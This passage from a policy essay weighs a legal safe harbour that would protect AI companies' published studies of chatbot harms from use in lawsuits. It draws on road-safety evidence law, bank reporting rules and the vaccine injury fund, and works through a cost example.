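Congress faced the same problem with dangerous roads. It wanted states to survey their worst junctions, but the states feared that injured drivers would use the surveys against them in court. A federal law therefore bars people from using information compiled for certain road-safety programmes as evidence in lawsuits over accidents. After Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a 1996 crash at a junction in Pierce County, Washington, he sought the county's accident records. The county had already asked for federal money to improve the junction. In 2003, the Supreme Court upheld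 the law but read it narrowly, so people could still obtain reports that the police had collected for other purposes.

Strauss and colleagues instead suggest a comparison with American banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. In return, the law shields the banks from civil claims over those reports. Because reporting is mandatory, this approach avoids the problem of companies that prefer not to look. But the reports are secret, so an exact copy for AI would inform only regulators.

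An AI safe harbour could protect a study only if the company registered it in advance, published it in full within, say, six months, and gave outside researchers the data to check it. People suing the company could not use the study to show that the company had known of a danger, but they could still use the original conversations, staff emails and outside research. The protection would end if the company found a serious danger and did nothing about it.

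The earlier invented example shows how much a safe harbour might help. The company expected to lose $5 million by committing to publish, mainly because of a 30 percent chance of a bad finding that would cost it $20 million. Suppose $15 million of that cost is legal. With the safe harbour, a bad finding costs only $5 million in lost sales, and the expected result in millions of dollars improves to 2 − 1 − (0.3 × 5) = −0.5. The company still expects to lose $500,000, so it wouldn't do the study. If a public fund also paid the $1 million cost of the research, the company would expect to gain $500,000. In this example, the safe harbour helps more than the grant, but the company needs both to expect a gain.

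Much of the $15 million legal saving would have gone to people the product has harmed, and the rest to lawyers. A family might lose a case because a jury never saw the company's best evidence that its chatbot worsened delusions. Claimants lose such evidence only if the company would have run the study anyway, as Meta did with Project Mercury, and a court might have forced it to hand over the results. If the company would otherwise never have run the study, claimants lose nothing, and they may gain if the research leads outsiders to investigate.

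One way to reduce the loss is to let claimants use the study to win ordinary compensation but not the extra damages that juries award to punish a company. Another is a fund that pays people without requiring them to prove fault. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. If an AI company had to pay much of the compensation, it would lose its reason to do the research. In the example, even with the grant, it would refuse the study if it had to pay more than about $1.7 million (0.5 ÷ 0.3) into the fund after each bad finding, so most of the compensation would have to come from taxpayers or a levy on the whole industry.

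A company that expects to be sued might also rush to study the worst harms it suspects, so that the findings are protected. The law could prevent this by denying protection to research on any harm that somebody had already sued over or that the company's staff had already documented. It should also exclude studies that companies finished before it took effect, because protecting those would deprive claimants of evidence without producing any new research.
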